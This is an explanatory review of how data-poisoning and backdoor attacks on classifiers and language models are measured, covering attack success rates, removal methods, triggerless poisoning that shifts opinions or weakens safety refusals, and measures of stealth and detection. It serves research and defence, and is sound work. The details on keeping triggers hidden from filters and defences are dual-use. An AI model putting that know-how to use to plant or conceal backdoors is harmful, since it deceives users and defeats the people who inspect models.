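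In 2026 an independent researcher repeated two of the removal experiments on one type of backdoor and published the results in a blog post. The researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat to answer ordinary requests with a fixed refusal when the trigger was present: "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." The original measure counted an attack as successful only if the response contained that exact text. By this measure, the ASR before any removal was above 99% for both models on 256 triggered prompts that weren't in the fine-tuning data.

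The first removal method ranks attention heads by how much each contributes to the fixed refusal and sets the output of the highest-ranked heads to zero. The second adds up the average activity of those heads on poisoned inputs to get a "backdoor vector" and subtracts it from the model's internal activity at one chosen layer.

To see what the models were writing instead of the fixed sentence, the researcher had Google's Gemini 3 Flash sort every response into four groups. A good response was appropriate and accurate. A strange one contained an appropriate answer along with something irrelevant or a minor typo. A wrong one contained an error, ignored part of the instruction or didn't answer the question. The fourth group was refusals, including made-up excuses.

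Disabling 32 attention heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat, about 3% of its total, lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to 65% when only the exact target sentence counted as a success. Counting every refusal as a success brought the ASR back up to about 99%. In 58 of the 256 responses, the backdoor still made the model refuse, but with some variation of "We are sorry" instead of the target sentence. On Qwen, disabling heads restored some good answers but also produced more wrong ones.

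The backdoor vector looked far more effective. Subtracting it at layer 20 of Llama-2-7B-Chat brought the exact-sentence ASR below 5%, a reduction of about 95%. But 69.5% of the responses at that layer were one slightly shorter refusal that began with "Sorry". The researcher therefore defined a behavioural ASR, which measures how far the model still is from its normal quality:

behavioural ASR = 1 − (share of good answers after removal ÷ expected share of good answers)

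The expected share is what the model would score if the trigger had no effect. If a backdoor makes a model refuse in unexpected words half the time, the exact-sentence ASR is 0% and the behavioural ASR is 50%.

| Backdoor vector, best layer | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of good answers | 65.6% | 73.8% |
| Share of good answers after removal | 30.5% | 20.7% |
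| Behavioural ASR after removal | 53.6% | 72.0% |
| Reduction in behavioural ASR | 46% | 28% |
| Reduction in exact-sentence ASR | 95% | 75% |

If anything, the contrast between 95% and 46% makes the method look better than it is. The Llama figures come from different layers, because the exact-sentence ASR was lowest at layer 20 while good answers were most common at layer 11. The researcher found about ten times as many good answers at layer 11 as at layer 20, which implies that only about 3% of the answers at layer 20 were good. By the behavioural measure, the method removed almost none of the attack's effect at layer 20.

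The result comes from a single-author study that has not been peer reviewed and tested only two fairly small models and one type of backdoor. With 256 prompts, the share of good answers on Llama has a 95% interval of roughly 25% to 36%, so the 46% reduction could plausibly be from 38% to 55%, even ignoring the uncertainty in the expected share. The judge's reported accuracy of 95.4% is also not fully independent, because the author, who initially agreed with Gemini on 256 of 280 responses (91.4%), settled the disagreements after reading Gemini's reasoning.

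The definition of a good answer is also strict. A correct response with a small typo counts against the removal method, as does any damage the method does to the model. If the method completely erased the backdoor but left the model unable to answer questions, the behavioural ASR would still be 100%. Behavioural ASR shows whether the model has recovered, while the share of refusals better indicates whether this backdoor is still active.

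The right figure to use also depends on the attacker's goal. If the attacker wants an assistant to turn its users away, any refusal will do, so the exact-sentence ASR badly overstates how much of the backdoor was removed. If the attacker needs a precise string, such as a command that another program will run, a paraphrase is useless, and a 95% reduction in exact-sentence ASR would be a real reduction in the attack's success.

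## How is poisoning measured when there is no trigger?

Some poisoning attacks have no trigger. An attacker might want a model to misclassify one particular photo, to become less accurate in general, to favour a certain brand, or to stop refusing harmful requests from anyone. Without triggered inputs to count, the attack success rate (ASR) as defined so far has no denominator. Researchers have to count something else, though many still call the result an ASR.

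### Misclassifying one chosen input

Here the attacker picks one input, such as a photo of a plane, and one wrong label, such as "frog". Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, write the condition for success as:

f(x; w) = y

Here f is the model, x the chosen input, w the model's weights after training on the poisoned data, and y the label the attacker wants. Any other wrong label counts as a failed attack.

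In a backdoor study, a researcher can test one trained model on 1,000 triggered inputs and get 1,000 results. When an attack has no trigger and targets a single photo, each trained model gives only one result, a yes or a no. To get a rate, the researcher has to train the model repeatedly from different random starting weights and count how often the attack works. If it works in 8 trainings out of 10, the ASR is 80%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 49% to 94%. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take roughly 250 trainings, all for one photo and one label. Because repeated training takes so much computation, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) ran 100 trials for most of their tests in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*.

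Xu and colleagues tested 900 attacks on CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes. Each attack tried to make a model misclassify one of 100 plane photos as one of the nine other classes. They trained eight models per attack at a poisoning rate of 1%. The average attack success rate was 78.94%, but few attacks had a success rate close to that average. About 59% worked in all eight trainings, and about 17% worked in three or fewer.

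Eight training runs are still few for judging a single attack. Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate as low as 68%, so some of the attacks that never failed would probably fail occasionally. The overall average is more precise, but less so than if the 7,200 results were independent, because each photo accounts for 72 of them. All the photos also came from one class.

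Xu and colleagues could partly predict which photos would be easy to poison from clean models alone. They trained 100 clean models for 40 epochs (passes through the training data) and calculated how often the models classified each photo correctly:

EPA = (number of correct predictions of the photo) ÷ (number of models × number of epochs)

For photos with a low ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), the average attack success rate (ASR) was 93.83%. For photos with a high EPA, it was as low as 47.28% for some target labels.

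A photo with a low EPA may get the attacker's label without any poison, so the researcher needs to know how often clean models give that label to the same photo. If 3 out of 10 clean models call the plane a frog and 8 out of 10 poisoned models do, the poison has raised the rate by 50 percentage points, not 80.

Xu and colleagues argue that evaluations should focus on the inputs that are hardest to poison, because averaging over random inputs makes attacks look more effective than they are. This makes sense when the attacker needs one particular input misclassified. But an attacker who would accept any of several inputs can pick an easy one, and the easy inputs are the worst case for a defender. The full distribution of success rates across inputs is useful in both situations.

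Fine-tuning can change what the ASR means. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues froze a pretrained network and trained only a final layer on 2,500 images. The starting weights were nearly the same every time, so they tested each attack only once. The ASR from this experiment is the share of attacks that succeeded in that single test, whereas the ASR from the earlier experiment was averaged over repeated trainings.

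### Lowering accuracy in general

A backdoor attacker wants clean accuracy to stay high, but in indiscriminate poisoning the attacker's aim is to lower it. The natural measure is:

accuracy loss = clean fine-tuned model's accuracy − poisoned model's accuracy

Both models have to be tested on the same data. If a film-review classifier fine-tuned on clean data scores 91% and the poisoned one scores 84%, the drop in accuracy is seven points, or 140 of 2,000 test reviews. A drop of one or two points may not be due to poisoning, because two equally good models could easily differ by that much on 2,000 reviews, and training with another seed can also change the accuracy.

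Indiscriminate poisoning aims to lower overall test accuracy, but the drop is often close to zero. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) found that earlier attacks by someone with access only to the training data often failed on deep networks. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) uses the same definition of success for attacks on models that reuse a pretrained network.

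*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) notes that most of these attacks assume that the victim trains the model. If the attacker supplied a trained model instead, the victim would notice its low accuracy when checking it. Other attacks preserve a model's accuracy but make it less fair, make it slower or make it use more energy. Accuracy loss does not capture these effects, so researchers have to measure the change in fairness, speed or energy use.

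For a language model that does many tasks, the loss in performance can be measured as the average drop in the tasks' own scores. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) used this measure for an attack meant to ruin the model's output whenever the input mentioned a chosen name. The name is technically a trigger, but ordinary users will write it without any help from the attacker. The researchers measured the drop after inserting the name into test inputs from 119 tasks that weren't in the training data.

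The clean model's scores fell too, partly because the reference answers still had the old name, so a correct summary with the new name no longer matched. When the poison covered only two training tasks, the poisoned model lost 10.6 points and the clean model lost 8.1, so the poison accounts for only about 2.5 points. With poison in 18 tasks, the poisoned model's loss ranged between training runs from 8.0 points, no worse than the clean model's, to 43.5.

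### Shifting an opinion or preference

An attacker may want a model to favour a politician, a brand or a belief. Researchers have measured such bias through the model's classifications, the subjects it mentions, its answers to direct questions, and the probabilities it assigns to favourable sentences.

In their other main experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make a model treat a phrase as positive. They inserted the phrase into negative test inputs and counted how many the model classified as positive. This is Kurita and colleagues' label flip rate, restricted to texts that mention the phrase. With 100 dirty-label examples and the phrase "James Bond", the rate averaged 92.8% over 13 tasks that weren't in the training data. With 100 clean-label examples, it averaged 55.6%.

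*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) had used a similar count, with 100 negative examples for each phrase. It tested only a few phrases because each one required training dozens of models. The success rate varied between phrases in both studies, so a result for one name may not hold for another. Wan and colleagues also used models based on T5, which is now old. Their measure shows that a model misclassifies negative reviews of James Bond films, but not that it would recommend the films if someone asked.

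Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, measured how often a model mentions a subject in its own writing. They altered 3% of a preference-tuning dataset so that the preferred answers to triggered prompts mentioned a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. This is a backdoor, but the formulas are easy to adapt to attacks without one:

attack success = f(trigger) − f(clean)

stealthiness = 1 − |f(no trigger) − f(clean)|

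Here f(trigger) and f(no trigger) are the shares of the poisoned model's responses that mention the subject with and without the trigger. The third share, f(clean), comes from a model trained the same way on unpoisoned data. A response that mentions Tesla five times counts once. If the shares are 60%, 3% and 2%, attack success is 58 percentage points and stealthiness is 99%.

Subtracting f(clean) removes the mentions that would have occurred anyway. But both formulas use the same f(clean), and the trigger could change how often even a clean model mentions the subject. It would be safer to measure the clean model with and without the trigger and use the matching figure in each formula.

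Averaged over four subjects, attack success ranged from less than 1 point for Yi-1.5-9b to about 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14b. The subject mattered as much as the model. For Llama-3-8b, attack success was 5.6 points for Tesla and 86.1 for Trump, both far from its average of 42.5. These models date from 2024 or earlier.

Without a trigger, attack success becomes f(poisoned) − f(clean). This same change lowers a backdoor's stealthiness score. For example, Llama-2-13b had a stealthiness of 83.8% with Starbucks as the subject, so its mention rate without the trigger differed from the clean model's by about 16 points. Fu and colleagues count this against the attack because a backdoor should stay hidden. If the change was an increase, an attacker who wanted every user to hear about Starbucks would count it as a success.

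Mentions can also be hostile, so their frequency doesn't show whether the model likes the subject. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked fine-tuned models 50 versions of "Name your favourite ..." and recorded how often the answer was the attacker's target. They also asked for the model's least favourite, to check that it hadn't just learned to say the target's name more often. A looser version of the main measure accepts related answers, such as "Christianity" when the target is Catholicism.

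After poisoned fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named Ronald Reagan in 74% of its answers, while the clean fine-tuned model never did. With 50 questions, the 95% interval for that rate is about 60% to 84%. The uncertainty is probably larger, because the questions are all variations of a single one.

Poisoning can also shift a model's preferences without changing its answers. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) uses a measure that could detect this. It takes a text that favours one of two rivals, swaps their names, and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions. The score is the percentage of 20 such pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the version favouring the attacker's choice.

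This measure needs no judge, but it does need a clean model for comparison, because an unpoisoned model may already prefer one of the names and so not score 50%. The researchers also wrote the test pairs together with the poison pairs, so a high score could partly reflect familiar wording. A preference for one sentence over another also doesn't show how often the model would recommend the product to a user.

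In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on data that included hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, then used a language-model judge to score the bias in the models' answers to 50 other questions about him. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum bias score. This measure captures tone, which a count of mentions misses, but it has all the problems of judging free text.

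### Weakening safety on every request

For safety, Bowen and colleagues used StrongREJECT's harmfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1. They fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples, of which between 0% and 2% were harmful, and then tested them on 50 harmful requests. Their main measure is:

learned overall score = score after fine-tuning − score before fine-tuning

Subtracting the earlier score allows for models that were already unsafe to different degrees. This was important because Bowen and colleagues were comparing 24 open models to find out whether larger ones are easier to poison. But the learned score includes the effect of fine-tuning itself, which can weaken a model's safeguards even when the data is harmless. The models fine-tuned with 0% poison are the right comparison. If s₀ is the score before fine-tuning, s(clean) the score after clean fine-tuning and s(poisoned) the score after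 poisoned fine-tuning, then:

(s(poisoned) − s₀) − (s(clean) − s₀) = s(poisoned) − s(clean)

Suppose a model scores 0.05 before fine-tuning, 0.15 after clean fine-tuning and 0.45 after poisoned fine-tuning. The learned score after poisoned fine-tuning is 0.40 (0.45 − 0.05), but clean fine-tuning alone gives 0.10, so the poison accounts for only 0.30. The score before fine-tuning cancels out when one learned score is subtracted from the other. The main plots in the study show the learned score averaged over the non-zero poisoning rates, without this subtraction.

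Bowen and colleagues couldn't score GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after fine-tuning them on the harmful data, because OpenAI's moderation system detected harmful behaviour and disabled the models. Leaving such models out of an average would make poisoning look less effective than it was, since the models that learned the most harmful behaviour are the most likely to be missing.

A refusal rate is easier to interpret than an average harmfulness score. In a separate test by Bowen and colleagues, GPT-4o refused 94% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 4% afterwards. But these requests included a jailbreak text that was also in the poisoned training data. The text worked much like a trigger, so these rates don't show how often the model would refuse ordinary harmful requests. To show that safety is weaker everywhere, researchers have to test requests with nothing added. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy,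 Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a later study of this type of attack, reports confidence intervals for harmfulness scores and includes a baseline fine-tuned only on harmless data.

Fu and colleagues measured damage to particular qualities with a reward model, which is trained to predict how people would rate a response. Their attack success is the clean model's average reward minus the poisoned model's reward on triggered prompts. For an attack without a trigger, the same formula would use ordinary prompts. On Llama-3.1-8b, the reward fell by 57.7 points for helpfulness and 8.1 for honesty. They conclude that honesty is more resilient, but this assumes that a point means the same on both scales. If honesty scores normally vary much less than helpfulness scores, an eight-point fall could be serious.

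The table lists what a researcher should count for each aim and what she should compare it with.

| Attacker's aim | Measure | Unit counted | Needed comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassify one chosen input | Share of trainings after which the model gives the attacker's label | One trained model, repeated for several chosen inputs | How often clean models give the same input that label |
| Lower accuracy in general | Loss of test accuracy | Ordinary test inputs, over several trainings | Clean fine-tuned model on the same test |
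| Shift an opinion or preference | Change in sentiment, mentions or stated preference | Responses or classifications concerning the subject, for several subjects | Clean fine-tuned model on the same prompts |
| Weaken safety on every request | Rise in average harmfulness score, or fall in refusal rate | Harmful requests with nothing added | Clean fine-tuned model, as well as the model before fine-tuning |

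## How is it shown that the model behaves normally otherwise?

A high attack success rate (ASR) is of little use to an attacker if the victim notices the problem before using the model. Researchers therefore try to show that their attacks are stealthy, but they use that word for three claims that each need separate evidence: that the model still performs well on ordinary tasks, that the backdoor activates only on its trigger, and that the attack is hard to find by inspecting the data or the model.

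Studies often treat clean accuracy as evidence of stealthiness. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) reports that clean accuracy fell by only 1.8 points on average and concludes that this "demonstrates the stealthiness of our method". That small drop shows that the model still works, but not whether anyone could spot the poison. Papers also define stealthiness differently. Dai and Chen called an attack stealthier if it had a lower poisoning rate. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) defines stealthiness as the percentage of a text that the triggers take up. Two three-word triggers in a 60-word review would give 10%, so a higher "stealthiness" means a more visible attack. Fu and colleagues' stealthiness score measures how little the model's behaviour changes when the trigger is absent, not how visible the attack is.

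### Performance on ordinary inputs

Researchers measure the performance drop by subtracting the poisoned model's clean accuracy from that of the clean fine-tuned model. They calculate accuracy loss in indiscriminate poisoning the same way, but a backdoor attacker wants the difference to be close to zero.

Many studies compare the poisoned model with the original model before fine-tuning, rather than with a model fine-tuned on clean data. That comparison mixes the effect of the poison with the effect of fine-tuning, which usually improves performance on the task. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) fine-tuned a small model on short film reviews and tested it on several kinds of review. On full-length film reviews from the IMDB dataset, the original model was 75.86% accurate, one poisoned model 86.65% and the clean fine-tuned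 model 89.16%. The poisoned model seems to have gained almost 11 points when compared with the original, but it was about 2.5 points less accurate than the clean fine-tuned model.

With 25,000 test reviews, a gap of 2.5 points is too large to be sampling error. It could still be due to chance in training, since three other poisoned models in the study scored between 86.20% and 89.43%. On the short reviews used for fine-tuning, the poisoned and clean models scored within a tenth of a point of each other, so a test on that dataset alone would have missed the gap.

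Comparing a poisoned model with the wrong reference model can also make it look worse than it should. Souly and colleagues tested one of their poisoned Llama models, the original model, and a model fine-tuned without poison on 100 questions from each of several benchmarks.

| Test | Original model | Clean fine-tuned model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science), correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
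| ARC-Challenge (harder science), correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest (harmless questions that look harmful), refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

On ARC-Easy, the poisoned model scores 20 points below the original model and 25 points above the clean fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning caused the drop, partly because the training data had no multiple-choice questions and the models became worse at answering with a letter. Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned model kept more of its ability because its training data was more varied. If so, the two datasets differed in more than the backdoor, and neither gap isolates the effect of the poison.

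The same poisoned model had a "clean accuracy" of 100%, but Souly and colleagues use that term for normal behaviour without the trigger, so the model could still have lost much of its ability.

The original model is a fair reference if it has had the same training as the poisoned one. In one of their pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues inserted five poisoned steps near the end of a 143,000-step run and then completed the run as usual. The original model had also trained for 143,000 steps, so it served as a clean control. The two models' accuracy differed by at most one point on eight benchmarks. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that use software tools, reports a drop of less than 1% on a chat benchmark, but it compares the backdoored models with the original models. If clean fine-tuning would have raised the scores, poisoning caused a larger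 drop than the one reported.

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared backdoored models with the right reference, controls that had received clean fine-tuning. They trained a few hundred backdoored models, and the post covers backdoors in six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The differences in score were mostly around zero on Winogrande, HellaSwag and ARC, which test commonsense reasoning and science knowledge. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, they ranged from roughly −7.5 to +10 points.

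Hughes and colleagues take this as a sign that simple poisoned fine-tuning changes behaviour even when the trigger is absent. Some of the change may be ordinary variation between training runs, which they could estimate by fine-tuning several clean controls with different seeds. Either way, gains and losses of this size can cancel out in an average, so reporting only the mean over benchmarks or models could hide them. Hughes and colleagues also found that their backdoored models were significantly more susceptible to ordinary jailbreaks, which none of these four benchmarks measures.

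Equal scores on a small test don't rule out a drop in accuracy. If both models score 91% on 2,000 reviews and the scores are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about -1.8 to +1.8 points.

Backdoors with a near-perfect ASR can clearly reduce clean accuracy. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, the image-warping attack WaNet reached an ASR of 99.8% on the CIFAR-100 dataset with 5% poison, but clean accuracy was 66.8%, compared with 73.3% for an unpoisoned model. Most of the other attacks in that study lowered the clean accuracy of the same kind of model by less than three points.

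### Activation without the exact trigger

Ordinary users are likely to discover a backdoor that activates on the wrong inputs. The simplest check is to run ordinary inputs and count how often the target output appears. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* did this with 5,000 general-purpose queries. One-word triggers falsely activated the backdoor on 0.8% to 1.2% of them, and two-word triggers on 0.2% to 0.3%. With five words the rate was 0.1%, or about five queries, while the ASR stayed above 94% for every trigger length. At a rate of 0.1%, an assistant that handles a million such queries a day would still have about a thousand false activations daily.

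Few ordinary queries look much like the trigger, however, so researchers also test inputs that resemble it. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, proposed the false trigger rate for this. They were concerned about triggers that are whole sentences. Users may never type the full sentence, but they may well type part of it. The false trigger rate is the ASR on inputs that contain only part of the trigger:

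false trigger rate = (non-target inputs with part of the trigger that the model assigns to the target label) ÷ (non-target inputs with part of the trigger)

Their own attack, with code published on GitHub as lancopku's *SOS*, is meant to activate only if all the trigger words are present.

Souly and colleagues' near-trigger accuracy measures how often the model behaves normally on inputs with a similar but wrong trigger, while the false trigger rate measures how often such inputs activate the backdoor. For a two-class model, the two add up to 100% if they are measured with the same altered triggers and the same non-target inputs. An attacker trying to stay hidden wants a low false trigger rate and a high near-trigger accuracy.

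The poisoned Llama model in the table above had a near-trigger accuracy of 93%, so it complied with about 7% of harmful requests that carried the wrong trigger, although it complied with none that had no trigger. In a pretraining experiment, Souly and colleagues found that adding more poisoned batches left clean accuracy unchanged but lowered near-trigger accuracy somewhat. Further training on clean data quickly restored near-trigger accuracy, while the ASR declined slowly. The backdoor therefore became more precise after the poisoning stopped, so a test right after the poisoning would have overstated how easy it was to discover later.

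Raghuram and colleagues tested a wider range of altered triggers on FLAN-T5-small, an old model with only 80 million parameters. They added a three-word trigger to the end of 181 positive reviews, without changing the labels, and altered the trigger in the test reviews. The table gives the ASR for this one model and for a clean fine-tuned control.

| Trigger in the test reviews | Short film reviews | Full-length film reviews |
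|---|---|---|
| Full trigger at the end, as in training | 99.2% | 72.9% |
| Full trigger at the start | 67.9% | 25.7% |
| Full trigger at a random position | 35.2% | 14.1% |
| One of the three words, at the end | 20.9% | 15.9% |
| One word replaced by synonym A | 97.5% | 64.4% |
| One word replaced by synonym B | 90.7% | 54.5% |
| One word replaced by synonym C | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Full trigger at the end, clean fine-tuned model | 9.9% | 6.7% |

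The backdoor depended heavily on the trigger's position, but this wasn't true of every model in the study. When Raghuram and colleagues trained another model with the trigger after the tenth word of each review, the ASR on short reviews was 84.9% with the trigger in that position and about 96% with it at the start or end. They suggest that the ASR was lower in the middle because a phrase inserted mid-sentence fits badly with the words around it.

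Longer fragments of the trigger generally worked better, but which words they kept also mattered. With a four-word trigger and a different fine-tuning dataset, removing one word lowered the ASR on short reviews from 100% to 90.7%, while removing another lowered it to 64.5%. A two-word fragment reached 87.9%, higher than one of the three-word fragments.

Synonyms also varied widely in how often they triggered the backdoor. The paper describes all three synonyms in the table as effective, but its figures for synonym C are close to those of the clean model. For the same backdoor, near-trigger accuracy on short reviews would have been about 3% if synonym A had been the only near trigger, and about 84% if synonym C had been. A single near-trigger accuracy is hard to interpret unless a paper explains how the researchers chose the near trigger.

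A high ASR on altered triggers can help or hurt the attacker, depending on the threat model. The attacker can reword the trigger to get past a filter that searches for the original phrase, but an ordinary user is also more likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

Hughes and colleagues tested models backdoored to comply with harmful requests, using candidate triggers much further from the planted one. They tried 12,000 random vocabulary tokens and a list of likely triggers. Most of the models showed no sign of the backdoor on harmful requests with nothing added, but many tokens that nobody had planted also made them comply. In one model, Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked around the middle of all the candidates. A test with no trigger would have suggested a precise backdoor, and a test with one near trigger might have done the same. The scan showed that fine-tuning had weakened the model's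 refusals more broadly.

### Hiding the trigger in text

How hard an attack is to detect depends on who inspects the system and what they can see. Yang and colleagues distinguish deployers, who may screen inputs for odd text, from users. A rare word used as a trigger is unlikely to be typed by accident but looks suspicious to a deployer, while an ordinary sentence looks natural but has parts that are more likely to appear in users' own text.

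For text attacks, researchers usually compare each input's perplexity, which estimates how natural the text is, before and after adding the trigger. A large rise suggests that the trigger looks out of place. Here a language model scores the input, whereas in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiments it scored the poisoned model's output. Researchers may also use a grammar checker to count the errors the trigger adds.

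The trigger should usually leave the meaning of the text unchanged as well. To check this, researchers use a sentence encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, and calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists:

semantic similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

u represents the original text and v the text with the trigger. A value near 1 means the two texts are almost the same in meaning, according to the encoder. This similarity also matters for the ASR, because a trigger that makes a negative review sound positive could change the answer of a model with no backdoor.

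These measures can disagree. One odd word may raise perplexity sharply while barely changing the meaning, and a fluent rewrite in another style may change the meaning a lot while barely raising perplexity. None of them fully replaces a human reader, and *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* also includes human ratings of its poisoned examples.

Yang and colleagues' detection success rate measures how often ONION, a perplexity-based filter, finds the trigger. ONION removes words one at a time and checks whether the remaining text becomes easier for a language model to predict. Raghuram and colleagues point out that such filters may fail if the trigger is a grammatical, innocuous phrase. A low detection success rate shows that ONION usually misses the trigger, but another filter might still catch it.

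### Footprints in three places

The most detailed measurements of stealth come from image classifiers. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (October 2026) measures footprints, which are observable differences between clean and backdoored behaviour, because nobody can measure how hard a backdoor is to detect by every possible method. It looks for footprints in the input image, the features (the model's internal representation of the image) and the parameters (the model's weights).

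Input measures compare an image with and without the trigger. Feature measures test whether triggered images form a separate group inside the model. Parameter measures test whether the backdoor is concentrated in a few channels, which are the units that respond to particular patterns in an image.

The study covers ten attacks, four datasets and three architectures, but it tests all ten attacks only on ResNet18, a convolutional network. It ranks the 76 ResNet18 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate by each measure, then calculates the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of +1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

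| Measures compared | Average rank correlation within a dataset |
|---|---|
| Input with input | +0.69 |
| Feature with feature | +0.61 |
| Parameter with parameter | +0.50 |
| Feature with parameter | +0.42 |
| Input with feature | −0.09 |
| Input with parameter | −0.28 |

Attacks with almost invisible triggers were no more likely to be hidden inside the model, and tended to leave a slightly larger footprint in the parameters. BppAttack, which slightly reduces the number of colours in an image, had the smallest footprint in the inputs, Adap-Patch in the features, and Grond in the parameters. Grond was the most balanced across the three, but in its worst category its footprint was still close to the middle of the range.

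Measures of how visible a trigger is can also conflict. On CIFAR-10, the small patch used by BadNets changed the image less in total than WaNet's warping did (13.2 against 46.5, adding up the changes to all pixel values), but its largest change to any one value was greater (0.811 against 0.173). A paper could therefore present either trigger as the less visible one by choosing the measure.

The results for image classifiers may not carry over to language models, which are usually transformers. The ranking of attacks by feature footprint was similar on the two convolutional networks (Kendall correlation 0.73), but much less so between ResNet18 and a vision transformer (0.35). The study's parameter measures don't work on transformers because they rely on convolutional channels.

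Many papers claim that a backdoor is stealthy because a particular defence failed to find or remove it. The same study checked ten defences on two of the datasets and found that each was most closely related to the footprint it was designed to exploit. None was a reliable test of stealth in general. A detector's result can also depend on how intensively the attacker trained the model.

Detection can also mean either noticing that a model is odd, which may be enough for someone deciding whether to deploy it, or identifying the trigger, which an investigator may need. Hughes and colleagues found it easy to tell that something was odd about their backdoored models but hard to identify the trigger. They assumed a defender who knows what the attacker wanted and has the model's weights but not its training data. Two methods that search for effective prompts found working jailbreaks but never the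 planted trigger. A scan that also measured how strongly each token disturbed the weights involved in refusal found the trigger 42% of the time.

### Failed attacks that look stealthy

When a model fails to learn a backdoor, there is little to detect. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* gives a clear example with BppAttack on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs.

| Measure | 5% poison | 0.3% poison | Unpoisoned model |
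|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 98.43% | 4.72% | not reported |
| Clean accuracy | 59.36% | 58.56% | 59.21% |
| Difference between triggered and clean features (DSWD) | 1.36 | 0.049 | not reported |
| Influence of the most influential channel (UCLC) | 7.9 | 3.95 | 4.19 |

With 0.3% poison, the model mostly doesn't learn to respond to the trigger, so it processes triggered images much like any others. The difference in features therefore almost disappears, and the parameter measure is lower than for a model that was never poisoned. These figures alone would make a mostly failed attack look extremely stealthy.

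Another feature measure, the silhouette score, fell only from 0.433 to 0.347. It is computed on the poisoned training images, while DSWD is computed on triggered test images. The model may have memorized some of the training images without learning a trigger that works on new images.

A failed backdoor would also do well on the other tests in this section. It need not reduce clean accuracy, and its near-trigger accuracy would be high because it rarely activates on any input. Dai and Chen's view that a lower poisoning rate makes an attack stealthier therefore holds only while the attack still works. On the same dataset, BadNets still had an ASR of 94.04% at a poisoning rate of 0.3%.

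The study recommends reporting the attack success rate (ASR) beside every measure of stealth. It also repeated its rankings without the weaker attacks, first dropping the 15 combinations with an ASR below 60% and then the 25 below 80%. The attack with the smallest footprint in each place stayed the same. But Adap-Patch and Grond each had only one combination with an ASR of at least 80%, so their top rankings among clearly successful attacks are based on very little data.

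## How does the attacker's access change the result?

A researcher who poisons and fine-tunes a model in her own lab is both the attacker and the victim. She chooses the data, the loss that training minimises, when training stops, and hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. In a real attack, someone else would make some of these choices, so what an ASR of 98% means depends on which ones the attacker makes.

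*A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes three scenarios, in which the attacker releases a dataset, a pretrained model or a fine-tuned model. It argues that studies of text models usually mix these scenarios up and so compare attacks unfairly. There is a fourth scenario when a company fine-tunes its own model on a customer's data.

Many papers describe access as "white-box" or "black-box", but they disagree on what the terms mean. Zhang and colleagues class data poisoning as white-box because they assume the attacker has full access to the training data and the victim's model. They call their own attack black-box because it needs nothing from the victim's task, although their attacker trains the model that the victim downloads. Cui and colleagues call attackers who only poison data "model-blind". The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence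 (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, also links data poisoning with white-box access, but there the term means only that the attacker can manipulate the training set. It is safer to ask who makes each of the four choices than to rely on these labels.

### Supplying some of the training data

In this setting, the attacker writes or alters some of the examples, and the victim chooses the loss, the hyperparameters, the stopping point and the rest of the data. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), for example, the attacker is an outside data provider who contributes a small part of the fine-tuning data and does not control training.

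The ASR then includes the chance that a training run the attacker has never seen will learn the poison. If c is one way in which the victim might train the model, and P(c) is its probability, the attacker can expect:

expected ASR = Σ P(c) × ASR(c)

Suppose an attack has an ASR of 99% under eight of ten equally likely training set-ups and 5% under the other two. The expected ASR is about 80%, but a study of only one set-up would report either 99% or 5%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the practical substitute is to test several plausible victims. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* tests several model architectures and standard training set-ups but makes no claim about extreme ones, such as runs with very few steps.

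A researcher can easily give this attacker too much power by accident. If the attack fails at her first learning rate and she switches to one where it works, she has let the attacker pick a hyperparameter. She can avoid this by using clean data to finalize the victim's training procedure before she measures any ASR.

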